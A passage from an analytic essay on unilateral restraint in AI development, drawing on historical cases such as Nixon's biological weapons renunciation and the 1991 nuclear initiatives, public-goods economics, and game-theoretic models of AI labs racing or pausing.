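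This reply is about conditions, so it doesn't fully answer the complaint that the aid freed Russian money. But aid frees a recipient's money only when it pays for something the recipient would have bought anyway. Suppose the United States gives $400 million for dismantling weapons, and Russia would otherwise have paid $200 million of this itself. The aid then buys $200 million of extra dismantling and frees $200 million for Russian forces. If every freed dollar hurt the United States as much as losing a dollar of its own, the lost advantage would be $200 million, or a third of the total sacrifice of $600 million. The aid would free no money if Russia would have done none of the work itself, but if Russia would have done all of it, the United States would lose the most advantage and gain no extra protection.

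In every version the loss cannot exceed the size of the aid, unless each dollar Russia gained did more than a dollar's worth of harm. The loss from a delay in a technological race has no such limit, because a few months' lead may be worth far more than anything a government spends during those months. Still, the argument over Threat Reduction shows that politicians notice even a small and uncertain gain to a rival. They debated that gain for years, although the programme took 0.03% of the federal budget and aided a country in steep decline.

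### Uranium from foreign reactors

A related effort removes highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear bomb, from research reactors around the world. The United States and the Soviet Union supplied much of this fuel to other countries during the Cold War. The United States has since paid for a large part of the work of returning it and converting reactors to fuel that is unsuitable for weapons. The sums for a single site can be tiny compared with national defence budgets. In 2002 a joint operation moved about 48 kilograms of the uranium from the Vinča institute near Belgrade to Russia, with Yugoslavia's agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American foundation, provided $5 million to make this possible. As with Threat Reduction, the United States kept its own arsenal while paying for restraint by others. It gave up no military advantage, since fewer countries with bomb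 fuel meant fewer possible threats to it.

### Why expensive cases are missing

These programmes are evidence that sole or leading payers spent little, but not that a country would refuse to spend a lot. There is a selection effect because cheap protection meets Olson's condition far more often than expensive protection, so any list of goods that one country supplied will contain mostly cheap ones.

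The list leaves out much of the record on disease eradication. CSIS counts smallpox as the only success among seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, so looking only at smallpox makes eradication seem cheaper and more reliable than it has been. The malaria campaign failed after spending more than $2 billion, at least twenty times the $98 million international cost of eradicating smallpox. The polio campaign began in 1988, aiming to finish by 2000, and has now spent more than $18 billion. No single country has paid for it. Miller and colleagues describe a programme that depends mainly on voluntary donations, with especially important roles for Rotary International and the Gates Foundation.

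The absence of expensive cases is stronger evidence that governments won't pay for expensive protection if they had more chances to buy it. Suppose there were two occasions when a single country could have bought very expensive protection that was worth the price. If governments take such chances half the time, the probability that they took neither is one in four. If governments never take them, the probability is one. Finding no expensive case would then favour "never" over "half the time" by four to one. But if no such chance ever arose, the list would contain no expensive case however willing governments were to pay, so the absence would not be evidence about their willingness.

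Countries have probably had few chances to pay a very large sum alone to protect everyone. The protection would have to be worth more to one country than it cost, and that country would have to be able to provide it by itself. Slowing climate change and eradicating polio are both expensive, but no country can do either alone. In 2004 local leaders in the Nigerian state of Kano stopped taking part in vaccination, and polio spread to several countries that had been free of it. A rich country that declined to pay the whole bill for polio may have recognised that money could not guarantee eradication.

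The United States has long spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on military forces that also protect its allies, so governments can clearly spend huge sums on protection that others enjoy. But these forces also strengthen the country that pays for them against its rivals, and critics expect AI safety to have nearly the opposite effect. This suggests that governments may care more about relative power than about cost.

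The selection effect therefore weakens both sides of the argument. Because a list of successes omits the occasions when nobody paid, supporters of the analogy can't use it to show that leading powers usually pay. Nor do the small sums give opponents reason to conclude that a leading power would refuse to spend a large one. If an American president believed that spending $500 billion would prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise fairly likely to kill most Americans, nothing in these three cases suggests that he would refuse.

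The evidence from smallpox alone is harder to dismiss. Smallpox is on the list because the campaign succeeded, so its funders should look more generous than usual. Yet the United States contributed about half a cent for every dollar it stood to gain, and when eradication was near it left others to fill a shortfall of a few million dollars. A government may underfund cheap protection even when paying for all of it would clearly be in its own interest. This is a reason to be cautious about using Olson's condition to predict what governments will spend, on AI safety research as much as on vaccines.

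The three programmes provide almost no evidence on whether a country will accept a weaker position to protect everyone. The countries that paid did not hold themselves back, but doing so would not have reduced any of these threats. Building fewer rockets would not slow an asteroid, and American restraint would not have stopped smallpox in Ethiopia. Evidence on restraint has to come from cases in which the danger came from something the country itself was doing or building.

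## When countries held back alone

Countries have sometimes stopped doing something dangerous without waiting for a rival to stop too, so the objection's first premise is wrong if it means this has never happened. Five such cases since 1969 are well documented. The United States moved first in four of them, and the Soviet Union in the other. How far these cases weaken the premise depends on what the country gave up, how much it valued that at the time, what its rivals did, and how the restraint ended.

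### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, confine its research to defensive measures such as immunisation, and dispose of its stocks. He set no conditions, although he hoped that other nations would follow. The weapons seemed to work, since trials on land and at sea had persuaded the US Army that it could carry out a large-scale biological attack, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study from a United Nations research institute (Bidgood and Revill, 2026).

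Nixon's science advisers concluded that pathogens acted slowly, had unpredictable effects, kept badly in storage and had little use on the battlefield. At a National Security Council meeting in November 1969, senior officials judged that the biological weapons programme's "military retaliatory value" was "not great". The United States had only a limited stock of biological agents, and its large nuclear arsenal was a more reliable way to deter an attack.

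The declassified papers from the review also suggest a programme without a clear purpose. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the review himself, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department collection. In the *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, officials complained that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical and biological weapons. Nixon kept the chemical weapons, which his advisers valued more, to deter chemical attacks and retaliate against them, as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* records. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. Two months earlier, an official had told Kissinger that the toxin programme was "not large" and made only what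 research needed, according to a footnote in *National Security Study Memorandum 85*.

Nixon also had something to gain. The CIA concluded in 1964 that even many less developed countries could acquire some biological or chemical weapons without much difficulty. A cheap weapon of mass killing mostly helps countries that cannot afford nuclear ones, so the United States may have strengthened its position by discouraging it. Critics at home and at the United Nations were also attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and renouncing germ warfare was likely to ease some of that criticism.

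The Soviet Union publicly moved towards the American position. It had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but by 1971 it accepted a separate biological treaty, and both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people nearby. The Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992. The United States had publicised the destruction of its own stocks and invited a Soviet minister to visit a converted facility, but this openness made little difference. Bidgood and Revill cite a senior Russian academic who told Western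 historians that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them.

The United States never rebuilt its germ weapons arsenal, even after defectors described the Soviet programme to Western governments. This suggests that officials in 1969 really thought they could do without such weapons, whether or not Moscow had them. Nixon's decision ended the danger from American stocks and helped to produce a treaty, but it delivered only a small share of the possible protection because the Soviet programme, which was the larger danger, grew.

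### Plutonium reprocessing, 1977

Used fuel from a nuclear reactor contains plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates out the plutonium, which a power company can use as new fuel and a government can use in a bomb. On 7 April 1977 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing. *The 1977 US policy to defer reprocessing* notes that he meant this example to turn other nations away from technologies that could spread nuclear weapons.

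A decade earlier, giving up reprocessing would have looked like a large sacrifice. Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, recalls that experts had long regarded plutonium fuel as indispensable for plentiful, cheap nuclear power. By 1977 the government no longer agreed. Carter cited "strong scientific and economic evidence" as well as the danger of proliferation, and said that nuclear power could be viable without reprocessing. The most visible loss was an unfinished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Carter said it would receive neither "encouragement nor funding", according to the text published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. If the owners could not finish the plant without federal help, it was probably not very valuable.

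The change had begun under Carter's predecessor, Gerald Ford, who put a hold on starting up the new plant five days before the 1976 election, according to a history on the website of the American broadcaster PBS. A fact sheet in the Ford Presidential Library shows that his administration had already decided to put avoiding proliferation ahead of economic interests. *The Carter Administration and American Nuclear Policy* (2002) describes how Carter, as a candidate, used his opposition to reprocessing to win over environmentalists while assuring the industry that he still supported nuclear power. Under both presidents, the government continued to separate plutonium for American warheads.

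France, Britain and Japan did not follow. France expanded its plant at La Hague and reprocessed fuel for foreign customers. Britain approved a large new plant in 1978. Japan started its pilot plant at Tokai in 1977, after negotiating for American consent, and later began building a much bigger one at Rokkasho. France did withdraw in 1978 from a contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, but probably more because of direct American pressure than Carter's example. All three countries were commercial competitors of the United States, not military rivals, so if they took the lead in reprocessing, the United States would lose export orders at most.

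President Ronald Reagan reversed Carter's policy in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not return. Clements (2024), who runs a group that monitors a nuclear weapons site in South Carolina, attributes this to financial and technical obstacles. Carter therefore gave up something that American companies would not pay for once it was allowed again. He could not have been sure of this in 1977, when many engineers still expected uranium to become scarce, so the decision was riskier than it looks now.

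### The Soviet pause in nuclear testing, 1985–87

Governments test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether new designs work. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and promised to continue the pause beyond the end of the year if the United States stopped as well. By the usual count, the Soviet Union carried out 27 tests in 1984. At that rate, it gave up roughly forty tests during the pause, which lasted nearly nineteen months.

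American officials thought that Moscow gave up little by stopping its tests. Some believed that the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just beforehand, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". The state of Soviet weapons development gives this view some support. Bidgood and Revill cite the historian Pavel Podvig's finding that the Soviet Union began only one new strategic weapons programme in the 1980s, while the United States was in the middle of a large modernisation. A mutual ban would also have hampered Reagan's planned missile defences. The Soviet Union stopped its own tests in the hope of halting the American programmes it feared most.

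But the early tests could make up for only a limited pause, and this one lasted much longer than Gorbachev had first announced. In March 1986 he said it would last until the next American test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. The United States tested again within weeks, but Gorbachev still renewed the pause in May and August. By December the Soviet government had counted 24 American tests and warned that continued restraint could cause "grave damage" to its security, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

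That statement was partly propaganda, but officials also privately wanted to resume testing. In an internal memorandum of 8 December, senior party and defence officials, including the defence minister, Sokolov, proposed announcing that Soviet testing would restart after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). They preferred to let the United States test first and take the blame, even if that delayed their own work by a few more weeks.

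The Reagan administration never joined Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that a moratorium was "not in our security interests". Officials also remembered that the Soviet Union had joined an earlier pause in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. They saw the new moratorium as publicity, partly because Gorbachev announced it a day after telling Reagan. In an August 1986 analysis, FBIS (1986), the American government's monitor of foreign broadcasts, judged that the latest extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in western Europe and the United States.

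The United States tested in February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that month. The pause had some results. The two governments held six expert meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, measured each other's explosions in 1988, and in 1990 ratified two treaties they had signed in the 1970s. The scholar Alan Collins, whose work Bidgood and Revill discuss, argues that the Soviet Union began to reduce Western distrust by continuing its pause when the United States refused to join.

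### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

The failed coup of August 1991 left American officials worried about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons and prompted the United States to cut its own. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use, and remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. It would also cut its stockpile of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds (Sokov and Potter, 2018). Bush also took strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several missile programmes.

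These thousands of weapons still worked, but their value had fallen sharply. The Warsaw Pact, the alliance they were meant to stop, had dissolved in July. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* noted that advanced conventional explosives could by then do almost everything short-range nuclear weapons had been designed to do. The navy already wanted some of the weapons off its ships, and Bush's national security adviser thought one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, was less enthusiastic, because he and his staff considered the forward-based weapons essential for reassuring allies. Bush also wanted to save money, since the federal deficit had reached $200 billion.

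Gorbachev answered on 5 October, eight days later, with similar promises. He said he would eliminate nuclear artillery shells and mines, take tactical weapons off ships, and stop Soviet nuclear tests for a year. Some of his senior officials had doubted that the American offer was genuine, but the Soviet economy was collapsing and the cuts would save money. A Soviet official estimated the savings at 11 billion roubles, or about $263 million. Bush announced a second round of measures in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, responded the next day.

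Bush was prepared to act even if Moscow did nothing, so the first step counts as holding back alone. But he had good reason to expect a response. The National Security Archive (2016), which published the declassified American and Soviet records, points out that he took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Before speaking on television, he telephoned Gorbachev, who was cautious but positive. According to Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Gorbachev also approved of Bush publicly expressing optimism about the Soviet reply.

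The Soviet response also provided most of the protection, because the weapons that frightened Washington were Soviet and scattered across a disintegrating country. American cuts made it easier for Gorbachev to withdraw them. Koch reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than in any other period. But Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were not legally binding and that neither side could verify them. Russia did not adopt every measure Bush had proposed, and the two countries never turned the cuts into a treaty.

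### Destroying satellites in tests, 2022

A country can test an anti-satellite missile by launching it from the ground at one of its own satellites. If it hits, the debris can threaten everyone's spacecraft for years. China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit eighteen years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Russia did a similar test in November 2021. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of this kind and said it wanted its promise to become an international norm.

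The United States gave up very little by making this promise. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, notes that the country destroyed a satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor in 2008, but has not said since the Cold War that it intends to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The promise also lets it fire such missiles at simulated targets, which creates no debris in orbit and would still help it develop a weapon. The Defense Department strongly supported the decision. The United States has many satellites, so it gains more than most countries from keeping orbits clear.

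Allies quickly joined the anti-satellite (ASAT) test ban. Canada did so in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, as the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) records. Thirty-seven other countries have now made the commitment. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed it by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

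Russia and China voted against, as European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* reports, and neither has joined. Two months before the vote, they and five other governments had called the commitment "a step in the right direction" but not enough to keep space peaceful, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint statement on the initiative on undertaking political commitment* (2022). India hasn't joined either. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile fired from the ground, so the 37 followers gave up something none of them had done. They may still have made a test more embarrassing for the three countries that refused.

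### Osgood's theory of small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for ending an arms race through one country's restraint. In an earlier talk, described in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he had observed that each Cold War move provoked a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image". He reasoned that if rivals copy each other's threats, they might also copy each other's concessions.

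Osgood called the plan Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. A country announces a small concession in advance, invites its rival to respond, and carries out the concession on schedule whether or not the rival has agreed. It then tries concessions of different kinds. If the rival responds, the next ones can be larger and riskier, but if it doesn't, the country keeps them small. Throughout, the country keeps enough military strength to defend itself if the rival cheats. Osgood put much more emphasis on this protection when he revised his criteria in 1980, according to an earlier article on the theory by Bidgood.

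A country following Osgood's plan starts by giving up little advantage, and risks more only after its rival's response has raised the delivered share. The plan therefore doesn't require a country to make a large sacrifice alone. But as Bidgood reports, the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler has pointed out that a rival that behaved well when little was at stake may still cheat when the stakes are higher. If the amount at risk doubles each round, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, a rival could give up a total of 15 in the first four rounds and then gain 16 by cheating in the fifth.

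President John F. Kennedy's approach to the Soviet Union in 1963 is the standard example of the theory. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others refrained, and within two months the superpowers had agreed on a treaty banning such tests. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. But the treaty had other causes, including fear after the Cuban missile crisis and years of earlier negotiation.

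Of the five cases, the 1991 initiatives fit Osgood's proposal best. Bush invited specific responses, received them, and then offered more. He departed from Osgood by starting with a very large step, which he could take because the weapons had lost most of their use. Gorbachev's test pause fits in part, since he announced it publicly, invited Reagan to join, and persisted through several refusals. But he mostly renewed the same concession, whereas Osgood would have varied the concessions and adjusted their risk to the response. Nixon and Carter both hoped other countries would imitate them, but neither planned a series of steps that depended on what others did. The anti-satellite promise might have been the first step in such a series, but Russia and China did not respond.

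The rejected pause also shows why small steps can fail. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a response to choose restraint that requires a large sacrifice and is hard to reverse, because this demonstrates sincerity. Governments are most willing to offer restraint that requires little sacrifice and is easy to reverse. Reagan dismissed the Soviet pause because he thought Moscow gave up almost nothing and could end it at any time. If Gorbachev had closed his test sites for good, Reagan would have had more reason to believe him, but the Soviet Union would have run a much greater risk.

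### Cheap, reversible or matched

The five cases suggest that countries may hold back alone only when what they give up is worth little to them, when they can easily resume, or when their rivals soon hold back too. If so, much of the objection's first premise still holds.

| Case | Worth little at the time? | Easily resumed? | Soon matched by rivals? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Not after the US destroyed its stocks | By treaty in 1972, but not in fact |
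| Reprocessing, 1977 | Probably, though many engineers disagreed | Legally, yes | No |
| Soviet test pause, 1985–87 | No, though worth less than to the US | Yes | No |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Mostly | Only where the US stored weapons and did not destroy them | Yes, within eight days |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No, only by allies |

Every case meets at least one of the three conditions, but this is weak evidence for the hypothesis because a case needs to meet only one to pass. Suppose each condition had a 50% chance of holding for any act of restraint, independently of the others and of the country's reasons for acting. Each case would then have a 7 in 8 chance of passing, and all five would pass about 51% of the time ($(7/8)^5$), even though the conditions explained nothing.

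A stricter version of the hypothesis, that countries hold back alone only when they give up little, is more informative, and the biological, tactical nuclear and anti-satellite cases all support it. The papers from 1969 are particularly good evidence because officials recorded their low opinion of biological weapons before Nixon gave them up. Without such records, it would be easy to argue in a circle by inferring that something had little value because a country gave it up. The reprocessing case is more doubtful because the poor economics of reprocessing became much clearer later.

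The Soviet test pause fits the stricter version of the hypothesis least well. The Soviet Union kept the pause going for more than a year after the United States had refused to join, even though Soviet defence officials wanted to resume testing and the United States carried out two dozen tests during the pause. The case fits the looser version only because the Soviet Union could start testing again. But resuming prevents only further losses and does not recover lost time, and the Soviet Union never made up for the American tests of 1985 and 1986.

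The Soviet Union could bear its pause in nuclear testing because the lost time mattered little. Each superpower had thousands of strategic warheads and could have destroyed the other regardless of what either learned from another twenty tests. A lead in testing could improve an arsenal but was unlikely to decide a war. A pause in AI development would be just as easy to end, but if a rival could use the extra months to gain a decisive military advantage, the country that paused might not be able to recover by starting again. If such an advantage is unlikely, the Soviet pause is a much closer precedent.

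Some promises of restraint may involve no sacrifice. In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in any region until the United States did so there, and it ended the promise in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich, who describes this episode in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, credits the promise with somewhat slowing the arms race in Europe, but acknowledges the argument that Russia may have held back because its industry could not build the missiles. The nuclear test moratoriums that India and Pakistan each declared after their 1998 tests are harder to explain this way, because both countries had shown they could test. The moratoriums have lasted through repeated crises without a treaty, but each country has matched the other's restraint almost from the start.

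Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral restraint may be more viable once weapons development has levelled off. The United States and the Soviet Union had both largely finished modernising their strategic forces by 1991. In 1985 the United States had not, and Reagan, who still had new weapons to test, refused to stop testing. AI development has not levelled off either, so in this respect a leading AI power resembles the United States in 1985.

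## How rivals respond when one side slows down

When one country cuts its pollution by more than its own interest requires, other countries may respond by polluting more. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) derived this result for two countries that share one atmosphere. It is a strong reason to doubt that a country does much to protect the world by holding back alone, as the objection's third premise claims it does with AI.

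Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains the mechanism. Each country benefits from the total reduction in emissions but pays only for its own part, so it keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost it as much as it gains. The cleaner the air already is, the less another tonne is worth. A big cut by one country therefore gives the others less reason to make their own. If $B$ is a country's benefit from the total reduction and $C$ is the cost of its own reduction, each extra tonne cut abroad changes what the country itself cuts by

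$$\frac{B''}{C''-B''}$$

tonnes. $B''$ is negative because each further tonne brings less benefit, and $C''$ is positive because each further tonne costs more, so the fraction lies between −1 and 0.

Suppose the response is −1/3, so each country emits a third of a tonne more for every tonne by which the others' combined emissions fall. If one country cuts an extra 9 tonnes and there is one other country, that country cuts 3 tonnes less, and total emissions fall by 6. If there are ten other countries, they undo 7.5 of the 9 tonnes. This mechanism alone can't raise total emissions, because the others never undo the whole cut. But according to Brandt, Hoel's worst case was a rise in total emissions. That requires some further effect. For example, early cuts might weaken a country's position in later negotiations. Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups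 to push their own government to cut alone.

Later work found exceptions. Brandt considers a country that privately learns that cutting emissions is cheap. By cutting deeply, it can reveal this to countries with similar costs, which then cut more. But the country that tries this is likely to be the most optimistic about how others will respond, so it will often be disappointed. In *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers*, Golombek and Hoel include the spread of cleaner technology across borders in their model, and it is then no longer obvious that cuts in some countries raise emissions in others.

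Hoel's mechanism would operate in AI if rivals worried less about their own speed once the leader slowed down. For instance, a government might reason that with the most advanced American projects paused, the world could tolerate a faster Chinese project. But unlike polluters, AI rivals also compete for something that only one of them can win.

### Three companies and one prize

When one company slows down, its rivals' chances of winning change. Gan's preprint, dated November 2026, models how the rivals would respond in a scenario with three AI companies. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan does not offer them as estimates of any company's capabilities or of the real probability of catastrophe.

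Each company chooses what share of its computing power goes into capability research and keeps to it until its AI surpasses human scientists in every field, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. The company's expected payoff is

$$e^{-(H_1+H_2+H_3)/3}\times e^{-rT}\times(\Pi p+B).$$

The first factor is the chance that no company causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would eliminate all three payoffs. Each $H$ depends on one company's speed, and each company contributes a third of the total hazard. The danger comes partly from having a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers and builds up over time, so a slower company is safer in Gan's baseline.

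The second factor slightly reduces the payoff the later the company finishes, where $T$ is the month it finishes. In the last factor, $\Pi$ is the prize for commercial leadership, $p$ is the company's chance of winning it, and $B$ is what the company is worth whoever wins. Gan sets the prize at three times $B$. Each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%, so a company with a year's lead over two rivals who are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

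When all three companies race and put 50% of their computing power into research, they finish in 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows Gan's results when one company commits to putting in less and the other two respond as they like.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company slows | Risk if all three slow this much | Delivered share |
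| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If the three companies had to pick one research share for everybody, they would choose 0.06%, which is close to a halt. This common rule would lower the risk to 6%. If one company adopted the same share alone, the risk would fall to 57%, achieving 27% of the possible reduction (calculated before rounding).

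The rivals slow down here, contrary to what the objection leads one to expect. Hoel's mechanism plays no part in their response. In Gan's formula, a company's own speed lowers everyone's chance of survival by the same proportion however fast the others go, so a rival has just as much reason as before to worry about its own hazard. It responds only because its chance of winning has changed. With one competitor almost out of the race, each of the other two wins about half the time instead of a third. The proportional gain in payoff from finishing a month sooner is

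$$\kappa\,\frac{\Pi p(1-p)}{\Pi p+B},$$

where $\kappa = 0.075$ measures how much a head start matters. This gain falls from 2.5% when $p$ is a third to about 2.3% when $p$ is a half. A company with better odds has more to lose in a catastrophe and less left to win, so it accepts a month of delay for a slightly smaller reduction in danger.

The response is weak, though. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, cutting research from 50% to 35% delays the rivals by only about two months, because their computing power keeps growing and extra research computing has diminishing returns. The rivals could even speed up if the prize were smaller. The expression above implies that if one of three companies withdraws completely, the other two go faster whenever the prize is worth less than $B$.

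Gan finds that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if $\Pi/B$ is above $N(N-2)$, where $N$ is the number of companies, and speed up if it is below. The threshold is 3 for three companies, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, and 8 for four. So the more companies there are, the more likely rivals are to respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

### Why the delivered share is only 27%

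The delivered share is only 27%, mainly because two of the three companies, which together produce two thirds of the hazard, never committed to slowing down. The low share has little to do with how the rivals respond. If they had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen to about 61% and the delivered share would have been 20%, so their partial slowdown raises the share.

The high assumed risk makes one company's restraint less effective, because another company would often have caused the catastrophe anyway. Gan also considers a scenario with a 25% risk at full speed. If the rivals in that scenario carried on unchanged, one company's restraint would achieve about 31% of the gain from a common rule, compared with 20% in the 75% scenario.

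The assumption that the companies are equal is also important. If the company that slows down produced 60% of the hazard because it was well ahead, and its rivals didn't react, its delivered share in the 75% scenario would be about 44%. So 27% is a reasonable illustration for one of three evenly matched competitors but probably too low for a dominant leader.

If the delivered share is 0.27, the inequality $d \times b > c + a$ means that a provider acts alone only when the benefit of full protection is more than 3.7 times what it gives up. This share is close to the quarter used in the earlier invented example, where the provider also lost advantage and ended up slightly worse off by acting alone.

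Gan's payoffs lead to a similar conclusion. A company that cuts research to 0.06% raises the chance that everyone survives from 25% to 43%, but its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Together with its later arrival, these changes reduce its expected payoff by about a fifth. If it could make the same safety improvement and keep its original odds of winning, its payoff would rise by about half. So even with a delivered share of 27%, a company would pay a moderate sum for this much protection, but the lower chance of winning the prize deters it from slowing down.

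A government might decide differently, because it would also count its citizens' lives, whereas Gan's companies count only their own commercial stakes. Cutting the risk from 75% to 57% would be worth a very large sacrifice to any government that believed those numbers.

Gan took the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5–10%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, or the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, three companies in the model don't settle on 50% research at any strength of competition. The companies also set their research shares only once, so a rival can't speed up later when it sees that it might win. And they learn nothing from each other's research, which probably matters most when the company that slows down is the leader.

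### A follower that learns from the leader

In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, also a preprint, one of two countries learns from the other. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's knowledge. The bigger the gap, the more there is to pick up. The follower advances at speed $a + \delta G$, where $a$ is the speed of its own research, $G$ is the gap in capability, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader.

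Now suppose the leader halts. One might expect the follower to draw level in six months, but it needs 12. At first it moves quickly, because it can still learn a lot from what the leader has already done. As the gap closes there is less left to learn, and eventually the follower has to rely almost entirely on its own slow research. If that research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u),$$

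where $u$ is the ratio of borrowed to original progress at the moment of the halt. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, $u$ is about 3.9. The follower then closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and needs more than eight for the second half.

When the leader slows down, its follower therefore slows down too. In this scenario, a 12-month pause uses up a six-month lead, so each month of pausing shortens the lead by about half a month, rather than the full month the objection assumes.

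How much the follower slows down depends on how much it was borrowing. Gan varies this while keeping the lead at six months:

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from the leader | Months needed to catch a halted leader |
| --- | --- |
| 81% (main scenario) | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 6.0 |

A follower that borrows nothing and has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than the original lead.

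Gan derived the 81% figure by taking the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and working out how much borrowing would make them consistent. The figure therefore can't serve as evidence that catching up would take 12 months. It also implies that the follower's own research amounts to only what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. Any country that could seriously compete for the lead probably does far more original research than that.

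Taken at face value, the scenario gives the leader a lot of freedom to slow down. It could cut research from 50% of its computing power to about 0.9% and never fall behind, since even that would match the follower's research. It could also stop research for three years. The follower would pass it during the pause but would then have nobody to learn from, while the leader would restart with far more computing power than before. The leader would still be the first, in month 40, to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It would lose its lead for part of those three years, however, and Gan acknowledges that a rival might use a temporary lead before either country finishes.

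### A solo pause that delivers almost everything

In the same scenario, the leading country can reduce the risk of catastrophe nearly as much by pausing alone as both countries can by pausing together. The risk is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader stops capability research for 12 months and puts the computing power into safety instead, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. Pausing alone therefore achieves 51 of the 53 percentage points of risk reduction, or about 96%.

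This is so different from the 27% for one company because the starting positions are different. Here the leader's AI accounts for 67 of the 80 percentage points of danger in a full-speed race and the follower's for only 13, whereas the three companies contribute equally.

The solo pause looks worse compared with a longer mutual one. The leader can't pause for more than 12 months without the follower overtaking it, but two countries that pause together can do so for much longer. A 36-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 2.3%, and the solo pause provides about 66% as much protection.

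Gan also assumes that the danger ends for everyone as soon as one country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect the world. If the follower's programme instead runs to completion and stays dangerous until then, the risk is 99% when both race and 94% when the leader pauses alone for 12 months. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers it to 79%, so the solo pause achieves only about a quarter of that reduction. The solo pause helps much more in this scenario if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety, because it then lowers the risk from 94% to 47%.

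### Slowdown rules that raise global risk

Some rules make the leader's own AI safer but the world less safe. Gan compares several ways for the leader to slow down while the follower races. The first three columns of figures apply if the danger ends when one country finishes, and the last applies if it continues until both have finished. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

| What the leader does | Global risk | From the leader | From the follower | Global risk if both finish |
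| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months at the start | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Uses 5% of computing for research throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Uses 0.85% of computing for research throughout | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

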